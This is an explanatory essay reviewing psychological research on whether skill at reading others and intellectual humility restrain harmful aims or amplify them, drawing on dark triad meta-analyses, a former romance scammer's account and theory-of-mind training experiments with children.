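# Perspective-taking and intellectual humility in the service of harmful ends

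## What are perspective-taking and intellectual humility, and how could they affect a person's aims?

Perspective-taking is deliberately considering a situation from another person's point of view. Intellectual humility is recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong and that one's knowledge is limited. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied the two as virtues or as ingredients of wisdom, but both are also useful to people with bad intentions. A swindler needs to know how his story sounds to the listener, and he does better if he notices when he has guessed wrong. Research on personality, deception, negotiation and wisdom bears on whether these skills restrain a person's aims or only help the person achieve them. The question now applies to AI as well, because some researchers propose training AI systems in the same skills to make them safer.

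One man has used perspective-taking both to harm people and to protect them. Chris, who lives in Nigeria and told his story in CBS News' *Former romance scammer shares tricks from "playbook", educates potential victims*, spent years posing online as a deployed soldier and single father. He looked for older single women and people with troubled relationships because he understood that they wanted someone to love. He worked from a playbook that called for complimenting a woman, texting her morning and night, remembering the names of her children and pets, and never asking for money directly. He would have a local restaurant deliver a pizza to her door because he expected her to conclude that a man who did this must be real. According to KSL's *Former romance scammer reveals his secrets*, he made $70,000 over five years. Chris now works for Social Catfish, a company that verifies online identities,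 and teaches people how to avoid romance scammers, presumably with much the same knowledge of lonely people that he had as a scammer.

### The terms

Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily sharing the feeling. Chris had it when he predicted what the pizza would mean. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling or being moved by it, as Chris would have been if a woman's loneliness had made him sad too. Empathic concern is caring about the other person's welfare. A neighbour who sees that a widow has stopped going out and wants her life to go better has it, whether or not he feels her grief. Empathic concern is already an aim, while cognitive empathy is not. Affective empathy may or may not lead to helping, since a person upset by someone else's suffering can also find relief by walking away.

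Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and feelings to others. Psychologists usually measure it with tasks that have right answers. In a classic task, a child hears about a boy who puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child passes by predicting that the boy will look in the cupboard. Perspective-taking is an activity, and people can do it inaccurately. A manager who imagines how an announcement about shifts will sound to the night staff is taking their perspective, even if she is quite wrong.

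Researchers have not settled on this vocabulary. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) tried to standardize it with a panel of 45 researchers, 85% of whom agreed to replace "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing". The panel also favored reserving "theory of mind" for one way of understanding people, the use of everyday knowledge about how minds work. The panel did not agree unanimously on any definition. Questionnaires still use the older terms, so it helps to check what a study measured before trusting the label.

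Metacognition is monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, as when a student notices that she has not understood a page and reads it again. Intellectual humility draws on metacognition. A doctor is intellectually humble if she considers her treatment the best available but expects that new evidence could change her mind. Doubt that comes from a lack of confidence rather than from considering the evidence does not count. Some researchers also include a social part. *Metacognitive and Interpersonal Intellectual Humility Are Asymmetrically Associated with Well-Being* (2026) separates a person's appreciation of their own limits from a part that concerns other people. Prinzing, the psychologist who wrote the paper, explained in PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* that the reasons to expect intellectual humility to improve well-being all involved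 the social part, while the reasons to expect it to reduce well-being all involved the self-focused part. Treating the two parts as one trait can apparently hide this difference.

Displayed humility is behaviour that makes a person look humble, whether or not they are. For example, a politician might begin with "I may be wrong" but have no intention of listening to the reply.

Perspectival metacognition is the part of metacognition that manages and integrates different viewpoints. It includes intellectual humility, perspective-seeking and balancing interests. An executor dividing a dead parent's belongings uses it when she asks each sibling what matters to them, doubts her first reading of the quarrel, and looks for a division they can all accept. Balancing interests already involves a partly decent aim if a person gives other people's interests weight for their own sake, but a ruthless negotiator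 can map the same interests to find out who will give way. Perhaps for that reason, one psychological model of wisdom lists moral aspirations separately from perspectival metacognition.

The dark triad is a set of three overlapping personality traits. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies, briefly describes each one. Narcissism involves feeling superior, bragging and wanting to dominate, as in a colleague who takes the best assignments because he thinks he deserves them. Machiavellianism combines coldness, a lack of firm moral standards and a tendency to manipulate, as in someone who befriends a manager to get a promotion and then drops her. Psychopathy involves superficial charm, deceit and a lack of remorse. A psychopathic person might empty a friend's bank account and feel no guilt. These traits are inclinations, so someone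 who tends to manipulate people isn't necessarily good at it.

### Two kinds of humility

Intellectual humility is easy to confuse with Honesty-Humility, one of six broad dimensions in the HEXACO model of personality. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, divide Honesty-Humility into sincerity (not flattering people for favours), fairness (not cheating or stealing), greed avoidance (little interest in wealth and status) and modesty (no claim to special treatment). None of these concerns the limits of one's knowledge, so a person can have either trait without the other. A fraudster, for example, can be careful to acknowledge what he does not know.

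Honesty-Humility is a moral trait. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, cite its standard definition, which is based on cooperating with people even when one could exploit them without retaliation. Low scorers flatter, break rules for profit and feel entitled. These traits are close to those that define the dark triad, so low Honesty-Humility overlaps with it by definition. In a sample of 164 people, Lee and Ashton (2004) found that Honesty-Humility correlated at -0.72 with psychopathy, -0.57 with Machiavellianism and -0.53 with narcissism, where -1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation.

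Psychologists disagree about how complete the overlap is. Some earlier work estimated the shared variance (the proportion of the differences between people that two measures have in common) at up to 90%. Horsten and colleagues put it at about 66% across four studies with more than 2,500 participants. They argue that the common core of dark traits includes not only low Honesty-Humility but also a lack of empathy, and spite, such as being willing to pay to see a disliked classmate fail an exam. In *The dark core and honesty-humility*, Flakus (2025) again found a nearly perfect relation, among 677 mostly young women, along with some evidence that the constructs differ. Either way, a finding that people who score high on the dark triad lack Honesty-Humility mostly shows that exploitative people exploit others, and is not evidence that they are unaware of their own limits.

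Bowes (2019), in *Expanding the Nomological Network of Intellectual Humility*, gave 573 people the HEXACO personality inventory and five scales of intellectual humility. The scale that focuses on how people assess their own beliefs correlated with Honesty-Humility at only 0.21 (about 4% shared variance), with fairness at 0.12, and with greed avoidance at 0.03. The other four scales, which also ask about conduct towards other people, correlated with Honesty-Humility at 0.38 to 0.53. So the more narrowly a scale measures knowing one's limits, the less it correlates with honesty. These are all self-reports, and people who overrate their humility may overrate their honesty too.

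### Three claims about skill and ends

According to the constraint claim, skill in understanding others and oneself limits or improves the ends a person pursues. This could happen in at least two ways. A thief who understands what the loss will do to his victim may begin to care about her. Or a thief who knows that his beliefs can be wrong may start to doubt that he deserves the money. If the claim is true, an ill-meaning person whose skill improves should attempt less harm, even where he could get away with it.

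According to the independence claim, people's skill at perspective-taking can vary separately from their aims. If so, some cruel people should be good at reading others, some kind people should be bad at it, and training the skill should leave people's aims roughly unchanged. Research on empathy gives the claim some initial support. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* (Stietz, Jauk and colleagues, 2019) reviews behavioural and neural evidence that sharing a person's emotions is distinct from taking that person's perspective. *Empathy* (Zaki, 2016) treats the motivation to help as a further component, though one that often follows when people share and understand a feeling.

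Independence in this sense is compatible with some correlation. In Bowes's data, the belief-focused humility scale correlated at 0.56 with self-reported perspective-taking and at 0.38 with empathic concern. The second correlation gives the constraint claim some support, but it leaves about 86% of the variance in concern unshared. Concern may also lead to humility rather than result from it, since people who care about others have more reason to listen to them.

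The amplifier claim is that skill increases the effect of whatever ends a person already has. Kant made a version of this claim about self-control and calm deliberation in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*. He thought these qualities were useful, but that the coolness of a villain makes him "far more dangerous". If the amplifier claim is right, greater skill leads well-meaning people to do more good and ill-meaning people to do more damage. This could be true even if skill also restrains people's aims somewhat. Better understanding might soften a swindler's aims a little and make him much more effective at pursuing what remains of them.

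A fall in harm would not establish the constraint claim either, because people also refrain from harm when it would not benefit them. Kant's example is a prudent tradesman who charges a child the same price as anyone else because his business depends on it. More social understanding could lead a dishonest shopkeeper to do the same, by showing him how customers react when they discover a cheat. This would change his means but not his end, which would still be profit, and he would overcharge again once he was sure that nobody could find out. Kant denied moral worth even to help that comes from sympathy, but for the constraint claim sympathy counts as a better end, because a sympathetic seller has a reason to keep the price fair when nobody is checking. Telling a change of ends from a change of means requires making exploitation safe and profitable and seeing who still refrains.

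This test gives no clear result for Chris. KSL reports that he has faced threats for exposing his methods, which suggests he wasn't only thinking of his own safety, but he has also found legitimate work. His understanding of his victims cannot by itself explain the change, because he already had it while he was taking their money.

### Skill times motive

A toy model shows why good average results prove little. In the model, a person's effect on others equals skill multiplied by motive. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and motive is +1 for the 90% of people who mean well and -1 for the 10% who mean ill. Everyone's skill then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while their motives stay the same.

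| | Skill 0.2 | Skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each well-meaning person | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Effect of each ill-meaning person | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| Average effect | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The change raises the average from 0.9 × 0.2 - 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16 to 0.9 × 0.8 - 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.64. Society looks four times better off, even though each ill-meaning person does four times as much harm.

Comparing people at a single moment can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of a population has skill 0.2, the other half has skill 0.8, and 10% of each half is ill-meaning. Skill then correlates with good outcomes at about 0.57, which is strong by the standards of psychology, even though skill has no influence on motive in this population. A positive average link between skill and good outcomes may therefore reflect only that most people mean well, and it does not show that skill constrains anyone. To test whether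 skill constrains people, a researcher has to study the ill-meaning ones separately, and preferably change their skill and observe what they do with it.

The model also shows roughly how strong the constraint would have to be. If an ill-meaning person's skill rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the motive must weaken from -1 to -0.25 for the harm to stay the same. A smaller improvement in motive would leave the victims worse off than before.

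Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that a malicious person does as much harm as a kind person does good. A swindler with many victims may do far more. If the motive of the 10% is set at -9, the average effect is zero at every level of skill, and if it is below -9, more skill makes things worse on average. The second assumption is that victims' skill doesn't change. Raising everyone's skill raises theirs too, and a woman who understands how a romance scammer thinks may ask for a video call, as Chris now advises, and the scammer will usually find an excuse to refuse. The fourfold increase in harm applies best when the exploiter gains the skill and the target does not.

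## Do manipulative people read others unusually well?

Films and crime reporting portray gifted manipulators as people who immediately see what a stranger wants or fears and use it. Psychologists have found the idea plausible too. According to *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, it "seems natural to assume" that people high in Machiavellianism read other minds easily. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, describe a similar view that psychopathic people's charm and manipulativeness are signs of intact cognitive empathy.

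People who often manipulate others don't necessarily understand them well, because they may be doing it badly. The literature review *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* covers a study by Doyle, who suggests that psychopathic people may owe their reputation as manipulators to how often they try, and notes that the evidence for their success is mixed. People probably add to this reputation by retelling stories of successful swindles and forgetting the failed attempts.

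### What people report about themselves

*Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) is a meta-analysis that combines 14 studies, in which 5,328 participants from the general population filled in questionnaires about their dark traits and empathy. A meta-analysis like this gives an average correlation across studies that may disagree.

| Trait | Correlation with cognitive empathy | Correlation with affective empathy |
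|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | 0.061 (not significant) | -0.134 |
| Machiavellianism | -0.089 | -0.291 |
| Psychopathy | -0.229 | -0.347 |

Correlations with cognitive empathy don't suggest that manipulative people read others unusually well. People high in Machiavellianism, the trait closest to what most of us mean by manipulative, report slightly less understanding of others, although the two measures share less than 1% of their variance. Psychopathy is also negatively correlated with cognitive empathy, with about 5% shared variance. Only narcissism has a positive correlation, and it is too small to distinguish from zero.

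The differences in affective empathy are larger. It shares about 8% of its variance with Machiavellianism and 12% with psychopathy. So a typical person high in Machiavellianism reports understanding others nearly as well as anyone else does, but sharing their feelings less.

The results behind these averages vary widely between studies. Shukla and Upadhyay calculated prediction intervals, which show where the true correlation in a new study would probably fall. For psychopathy and cognitive empathy, the interval runs from -0.640 to 0.182, so a new study could find anything from a severe deficit to a slight advantage. For narcissism, it runs from -0.174 to 0.296.

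The choice of questionnaire may be part of the reason, although Shukla and Upadhyay found no clear sign of this when they compared studies that used different scales. Turner and colleagues gave 1,035 Americans several scales for each trait. One psychopathy scale correlated with cognitive empathy at 0.06 on one empathy questionnaire and at -0.20 on another. The people and their psychopathy scores were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the empathy questions were asked.

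Burghart and Mier avoided this problem by accepting only one empathy questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which has separate scales for perspective-taking and empathic concern. Their meta-analysis, which also covers people's awareness of their own emotions, draws on 72 articles and 15,016 participants. Psychopathy correlated at -0.22 with perspective-taking and at -0.29 with empathic concern.

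One result comes closer to the popular picture of manipulative people as cold but perceptive. In a sample of 670 Americans, also in the literature review, Kaufman and colleagues found that a combined dark triad score correlated at -0.14 with cognitive empathy. When they controlled for affective empathy, the relation turned positive, at 0.12. This means that among people who share others' feelings to the same degree, those with darker traits report understanding others slightly better. However, the effect is very small and relies on self-reports.

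### Why self-reports are weak evidence of ability

On one item in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, people rate how far they try to look at both sides of every question. Their answers measure a habit, or perhaps an ideal, which could be quite different from their skill at working out what another person thinks. For example, a sharp negotiator who considers the other side only when money is at stake can truthfully disagree with the item, while someone kind but obtuse can truthfully agree.

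People also have trouble judging this skill in themselves, because they seldom find out that they have misread someone. A guest who mistakes a host's politeness for enthusiasm may never learn of the error. In their 2019 meta-analysis, *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, Murphy and Lilienfeld found that self-rated cognitive empathy explains only about 1% of the variance in performance on tasks that measure it. Shukla and Upadhyay broadly agree, saying that self-reports reflect the motivation to empathize more than the skill.

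Pajevic and colleagues studied 576 Serbian adults and found that people high in narcissism rated their own cognitive empathy higher (a correlation of 0.17) but did no better on a test of recognizing emotions. Kajonius and Björkman measured empathy as both a disposition and an ability in 278 people in Sweden. Dark traits had a strong negative relation to the disposition and almost none to the ability. Participants with dark traits could apparently read people about as well as others could, but were less inclined to.

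The correlation of -0.22 therefore shows that psychopathic people report taking other people's perspective less often. It is weak evidence of how well they do it when they try.

### Tests with right answers

Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, excluded empathy questionnaires and pooled results only from tasks with right and wrong answers. In one common task, participants look at photographs of people's eyes and choose the word that best describes each person's state of mind. In another, they read short stories and have to notice a faux pas, such as a visitor mocking a vase without knowing that her host made it.

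Across 42 studies with 7,463 participants, people with more psychopathic traits tended to do slightly worse on tasks that test how well they read others. The correlation was -0.126, which means the two measures share about 1.6% of their variance. Song and colleagues cite meta-analyses that put the impairment at about 0.5 in schizophrenia, 0.28 in major depression and 0.21 in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The result hardly changed when they separated adults from children, or questionnaires about psychopathy from clinical ratings. It also held for stricter tasks, where participants must represent someone's mental state and keep it apart from their own (-0.112).

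Song and colleagues found that psychopathy was correlated with worse performance both on tasks about feelings (-0.118) and on tasks about thoughts and intentions (-0.146), with no significant difference between the two. This counts against several researchers' proposal that psychopathic people are bad at recognizing feelings but good at working out beliefs and intentions, which matter more for deceiving someone. A smaller study does support the proposal. As Burghart and Mier describe it, Dolan and Fullam found that psychopathic offenders recognized and understood faux pas as well as a control group did, but were worse at understanding how the people involved would feel. The pooled result deserves more weight, since Dolan and Fullam had only 28 psychopathic participants.

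The result somewhat surprised Song and colleagues. They suggest that psychopathic people may rely on assumptions about what others think, or use shallow deception and flattery without really understanding the target. They also observe, anecdotally, that such flattery can look exaggerated and insincere. Consistent with their suggestion, the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy, which includes lying, manipulation and callousness, had a slightly stronger link to poor performance (-0.130) than the impulsive and antisocial side (-0.112). If reading people well made someone manipulative, the manipulative side should have the weaker link.

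The suggestion remains tentative because nobody in these studies had to deceive anyone. A man uninterested in photographs of eyes may still pay close attention to the face of someone who is about to lend him money. Participants also have little reason to try hard on the tests, and psychopathic participants may be less willing than others to make an effort for a researcher.

Small sample sizes help explain why researchers disagreed for so long. Song and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of -0.126. The typical study in their collection had about a 22% chance. Some comparisons of prisoners involved fewer than 20 psychopathic men. Finding no deficit in a study that small doesn't show that the ability is intact.

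Research on recognizing emotions in faces and voices gives a similar impression. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* cites many studies in which people with higher dark triad scores did worse. There are exceptions, though. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, mentions a study in which bullies were good at identifying what causes other people's emotions.

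### How many skilled exploiters does a correlation of -0.126 allow?

Even if psychopathic people are worse than average at reading others, some could still be very skilled exploiters. Suppose that psychopathic traits and skill on theory-of-mind tasks both follow a bell curve and correlate at -0.126. Among the 1,000 most psychopathic people in a group of 10,000, about 410 would be better than average at reading people. About 65 would be among the 1,000 best in the whole group, compared with 100 if the two were unrelated.

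Psychopathic people are about a third less likely than chance would predict to be excellent readers of others, but a town of 10,000 would still have 65 excellent readers among its 1,000 psychopathic people. These 65 may account for much of the popular image of manipulators. A victim who met one of them would reasonably conclude that manipulators are unusually good at reading people, and she would have no occasion to compare him with the other 935.

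The true correlation may be somewhat stronger than -0.126, because the tests are imprecise, which weakens the measured correlation. Even at -0.3, about 30 of the 1,000 would be among the best readers.

### Being able to take a perspective and doing it unprompted

A person may be able to take someone else's perspective but rarely do so without a reason. In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (2018), Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers separately tested this ability and the tendency to use it unprompted in male prisoners. The prisoners saw a picture of a figure in a room with dots on the walls, some of which could be behind the figure. On some trials they judged how many dots the figure could see, which requires deliberately taking its perspective. On others they judged how many dots they could see themselves, so the figure was irrelevant.

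Most people are slower to report their own view when the figure sees a different number of dots, apparently because they register what the figure sees without meaning to. Psychopathic prisoners showed less of this slowing. When they had to judge the figure's view, however, their own view interfered about as much as it did for other prisoners. The experiment suggests that their automatic perspective-taking is weaker, while their deliberate perspective-taking seems to work normally. Some psychologists doubt that the slowing involves perspective-taking at all, because a figure that faces one wall may simply draw attention to that wall, as an arrow would.

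Something similar may be true of feelings. In a brain-imaging study described by Burghart and Mier, Arbuckle and Shane showed 22 parolees pictures of people in pain. When the parolees were told to increase their concern for the people in the pictures, activity rose in brain areas associated with affective empathy, including among those with high psychopathy ratings. The sample was tiny, and more activity in a brain area isn't the same as concern, but the result suggests that some of what looks like an inability to feel empathy is a failure to engage.

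This matters for the constraint claim because understanding a victim can restrain someone only if it comes to him without his seeking it. A burglar who can't help imagining how the family will feel when they find the back door broken has a reason to hesitate, but he won't face that reason if he imagines the family only to work out when they leave for work. Deliberate perspective-taking is enough for exploitation, and these prisoners seem to have kept that kind.

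### Dark empaths

Correlations describe whole samples, so they can miss a small group that doesn't follow the general trend. In *The Dark Empath*, Heym, Kibowski and colleagues (2020) looked for such a group with latent profile analysis, which sorts people by the pattern of their scores. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and a computer program finds the average profiles that best account for the data and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group. The researcher repeats this with different numbers of groups and compares how well each solution fits. A shop could use the same method on its customers and find, without defining the types in advance, that some buy only bread, some buy only wine and a few buy a lot of both.

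Heym and colleagues sorted 991 people into four groups using eight scores for each person, three for the dark traits and five for aspects of empathy. The 128 people in the traditional dark triad group had dark traits and low empathy. Another 175, whom the researchers called dark empaths, had dark traits and high empathy. The remaining people had few dark traits, with either high empathy (357 empaths) or average empathy (331 typicals). The researchers chose four groups partly for convenience, since one statistical test favoured five but the fifth group contained only 1.8% of the sample, too few to analyse.

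The researchers had data on aggression for 301 of the participants, who rated how often in the past year they had excluded others socially, made malicious jokes at their expense or made them feel guilty. The table gives the average scores. The lowest possible scores are 10 for exclusion, 9 for humour and 6 for guilt.

| Group (people with aggression data) | Social exclusion | Malicious humour | Guilt induction |
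|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional dark triad (17) | 26.4 | 23.9 | 17.5 |
| Dark empaths (31) | 16.0 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| Typicals (117) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| Empaths (136) | 14.2 | 11.8 | 8.3 |

Dark empaths reported far less aggression than the traditional dark triad group. They reported somewhat more guilt induction than typicals and empaths, and more malicious humour than empaths. In another part of the sample, the two dark groups scored almost identically on psychopathy and manipulative tactics. If that also holds for the people in the table, the dark empaths hurt others less even though their inclinations were about as dark.

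The dark empaths scored high on affective as well as cognitive empathy. They said that they caught other people's moods and responded to their distress. Empathy goes with less harm among people with similar dark traits, which seems to support the constraint claim, but those feelings may have been what held the dark empaths back. The study can't show what perspective-taking does without them, and it tells us little about the cold, calculating reader of people that many imagine when they hear "dark empath".

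The groups are also small, with 17 people in one and 31 in the other. All the measures, including empathy, come from questionnaires, so some of the dark empaths may overrate their own insight, as Pajevic's narcissists did. The aggression scores have a similar weakness, because someone who is good at making others feel guilty may regard it as honest communication, and someone who knows how answers look may give more flattering ones.

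A study of cheating shows that this last worry is realistic. *The Sociable and the Deviant* (She, Ronay and den Hartog, 2025) applied latent profile analysis to the dark triad and the six HEXACO dimensions, and found five groups across three studies with 792 people. People in the "all-round malevolent" group admitted to bad behaviour at work and cheated in tasks with money at stake. "Social narcissists" didn't admit to bad behaviour, but they cheated just as much when they believed nobody could hold them accountable. If some dark empaths resemble the social narcissists, their aggression scores may be low partly because they don't admit to aggression on questionnaires.

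Later profile studies don't settle whether dark empaths are a real type. In *Beyond good and evil*, Skvarc, Patafio and colleagues (2026) found three groups among 2,332 Australian adults, with about 21% benevolent, 9% malevolent and 71% in between. No group combined strongly benevolent and strongly malevolent traits. However, the researchers sorted people by dark traits and by benevolent attitudes such as faith in humanity. They didn't measure empathy, so dark empaths could not have shown up as a separate group. With this method, different questionnaires can produce different types from the same people.

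### Does emotional skill make Machiavellian people more harmful?

The evidence so far concerns whether dark traits and social skill occur together, whereas the amplifier claim is about what the skill does in people with bad intentions. Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011) tested that claim directly in *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*. They studied emotion-regulation knowledge, or knowing how best to manage emotions so that a situation turns out well. A person with this knowledge can tell, for example, whether someone who is nervous before a difficult conversation would do better to rethink the situation or to suppress the nerves.

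Their first study concerned good motives. Participants completed a survey of moral identity, which is how important being kind and compassionate is to a person's sense of self. They then played a game in which each player took points from a shared pool. More points gave a player a better chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with a strong moral identity behaved more generously towards the group, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotions.

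In the second study, which concerned bad motives, participants rated their agreement with Machiavellian statements, such as that anyone who completely trusts others is asking for trouble. They also reported how they had treated people at work, including whether they had ever embarrassed someone in public. Machiavellian participants reported more mistreatment, and again the link was stronger among those with more emotion-regulation knowledge. A later review, *Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?*, points out that this knowledge was not directly related to mistreating colleagues.

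This pattern is what statisticians call an interaction. It can be written as

harm = a + b × motive + c × skill + d × (motive × skill),

where motive stands for how far a person's Machiavellianism lies above or below the average. One extra unit of skill then changes the harm by c + d × motive. In the second study c was about zero and d was positive. With made-up values of c = 0 and d = 0.3, a unit of skill adds 0.3 to the harm done by someone whose Machiavellianism is one unit above average. It takes 0.3 away from the harm done by someone one unit below average, and it makes no difference for the average person. A researcher who looked only at skill and harm would find no relation and might conclude that the skill is harmless. The toy model of skill times motive works in much the same way.

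Côté draws the same conclusion in the article by the Association for Psychological Science, where he says that "emotional intelligence is not character" and compares it to verbal or mathematical skill. The article adds that employers may still be wise to train their staff in emotional intelligence if they also enforce ethical rules. This advice is sensible under the amplifier claim, because the training would make some people more effective at hurting others and the rules are meant for them.

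The study has limits. Regulating emotions is a different skill from working out what someone else is thinking, although a manipulator would want both. Participants reported their own harmful behavior, and those who know more about emotions may be quicker to recognize that they humiliated a colleague, so they may report more harm without having done more. Machiavellianism could be more strongly linked to harm among skilled people either because skill makes Machiavellian people worse or because it makes trusting people even kinder while Machiavellians stay the same. Only the first would mean that skill amplifies harm. The researchers also didn't change anyone's skill, so people with more of it may have differed in other ways, such as by holding jobs with more power over others.

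Other studies partly support the amplifier claim. The later review describes a finding by Austin and colleagues that people with high self-rated emotional intelligence were prone to worsen other people's moods if they were also low in agreeableness. It also reports that high self-rated emotional intelligence went with less delinquency and fewer Machiavellian tactics among men, but with more of both among women. The amplifier claim doesn't obviously explain this difference, so something besides skill and motive must matter too.

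There is also some evidence for the constraint claim. *Emotional intelligence and the dark triad* (2024) studied 231 French managers who took a performance test of emotional intelligence. Those who did well on every part of the test were modestly less Machiavellian than those with weaker emotional skills. If one manager is picked at random from each group, the more skilled one is less Machiavellian about 58% of the time. The groups didn't differ reliably in psychopathy or narcissism. The study doesn't show what the skilled managers who were Machiavellian did to their staff, which is what the amplifier claim is about.

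### Which of the three claims fits?

The measurements best fit the claim that dark traits and the ability to read others are independent. The two are so weakly correlated that a person's score on a theory-of-mind task barely helps predict whether they would exploit you. A survey of 400 British adults by She and colleagues also found almost no correlation (-0.05) between self-reported perspective-taking and exploitativeness, an aspect of narcissism. Exploitativeness correlated more strongly (0.24) with misconduct towards employers, such as disclosing confidential information.

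Most of the correlations are negative, which gives the constraint claim some support. But a negative correlation doesn't show that understanding others improves anyone's aims. The influence could run the other way, since people who don't care about others have less reason to pay attention to them and get less practice at reading them. A third factor could also be responsible, such as general cognitive ability, which Kajonius and Björkman found explained most of the differences in how well people did on their empathy test. All 14 studies in Shukla and Upadhyay's meta-analysis measured people at a single point in time, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

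Even if the whole correlation of -0.126 came from skill improving people's motives, the improvement would be slight. Someone who rose from average to the top 2% or so in reading others would become about a quarter of a standard deviation less psychopathic, enough to move a person from the 90th percentile of psychopathic traits to about the 85th. In the toy model, a fourfold rise in skill increased harm unless three quarters of the bad motive disappeared. The model uses different units, but such a small improvement in motives would be very unlikely to make up for a large gain in skill.

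Affective empathy seems more likely to act as a restraint, because it has stronger negative correlations with Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and because dark empaths are less aggressive. However, the correlations are partly true by definition, since psychopathy scales measure callousness, among other things. Philosophers have used psychopathy in a related argument about whether understanding morality is enough to make people care about it.

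The amplifier claim has the most direct support, but that support comes from one pair of studies that tested a related skill and relied on self-reported harm. Better evidence would come from experiments that vary how much people consider another person's view and then record what they do when they can gain by deceiving that person.

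## Does taking another's view make people more honest?

Many three-year-olds can't yet lie, so researchers can teach them about other people's minds and see whether they stay honest. Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) did this with 42 children in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, the most direct experiment on this question.

### Teaching honest children about other minds

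The experiment began with a hiding game. Each child chose a favourite sticker and could keep it only by winning 10 candies. On each turn, the researcher shut their eyes while the child hid a candy under one of two cups. The researcher then asked where it was and looked under the cup the child pointed to. The child won the candy only by pointing to the empty cup. The 42 children had all pointed to the cup with the candy on all ten turns.

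Ding and colleagues randomly assigned some of the children to theory-of-mind training. In a typical exercise, a child saw a pencil box, guessed that it contained pencils, and found out that it didn't. The trainer then asked what someone else would think was in the box. The other children practised reasoning about physical concepts such as quantity. Both groups had six sessions, one every other day.

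The trained children improved on theory-of-mind tasks, while the control group did not. The trained children also lied more in the hiding game, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, this difference lasted 30 days. The researchers had the children play the game on six consecutive days after the training. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that both groups lied more as the days went by, but the trained children still lied more than the control group.

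These children already wanted the candy, but they apparently didn't realize that they could make the researcher believe something false. Once they learned this, they used it to get the candy. This fits the amplifier claim. It counts against the constraint claim, because learning how other minds work didn't make the children reluctant to mislead someone.

However, the experiment could hardly have shown that the training makes children more honest, because all of them were completely honest at the start. To test that, researchers would need to include children who already lie. The lie was also mild. The point of hide-and-seek is to keep the seeker from finding things, so some children may have thought that pointing to the wrong cup was just playing well.

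Children also learn to deceive without training. Neuroscience News' *Watching Children Learn How to Lie* describes a study in which, over 10 days, children played a game that rewarded deception. Most discovered how to deceive within the first few sessions and then did it consistently, although some were still losing at the end. Children with better theory of mind and more self-control learned faster. So Ding's training may have sped up something most children would soon have worked out for themselves.

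It's less clear which part of theory of mind matters. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Children who understood that people want different things, and that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is in it, lied more later. Understanding false beliefs, which Ding's training concentrated on, did not predict later lying. Perhaps a child can start lying once they know that the researcher didn't see where the candy went.

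*Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review, includes some further evidence that training has an effect. In one study, autistic children and adolescents who learned to reason about false beliefs then deceived more successfully in a game than others who had no training. Learning to deceive can also improve theory of mind, as it did in a later experiment in which Ding and colleagues taught children to deceive in the hiding game.

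### The same ability goes with lying and with helping

*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14. Children with better theory of mind tended to lie more or lie better (a correlation of 0.23). The link was weakest for lying spontaneously and strongest for maintaining a lie, for example by giving follow-up answers consistent with it. This suggests that understanding other minds has more to do with how well children lie than with whether they choose to.

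Children with better theory of mind also tend to be a little kinder. *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12 and found a correlation of 0.19 between theory of mind and helping, cooperating with or comforting others. The link was slightly stronger in children aged six and over.

Children with a better theory of mind tend to lie more, according to the first meta-analysis, and to help more, according to the second. The two correlations are about the same size, and each leaves around 95% of the variance unexplained. Part of both may simply reflect more mature children being more capable in general. If theory of mind improved children's aims, we might expect it to go with more helping and less lying. Instead, it goes with more of both, as the independence claim predicts.

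A child can lie to be kind, though. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) changed the hiding game so that a lie would benefit somebody else. Among 109 preschoolers, those who better understood false beliefs told more of these lies too.

Gao and colleagues tested whether training affected polite lies in older children. They gave 9- and 10-year-olds a disappointing gift to see whether they would pretend to like it. Of the 115 children recruited, 35 already told such lies and 14 didn't finish the training or the later test, which left 66. About half of these spent four weekly sessions discussing what story characters believed and intended, while the others discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the training, the first group was more likely to tell a polite lie about the gift, but the difference had disappeared six months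 later.

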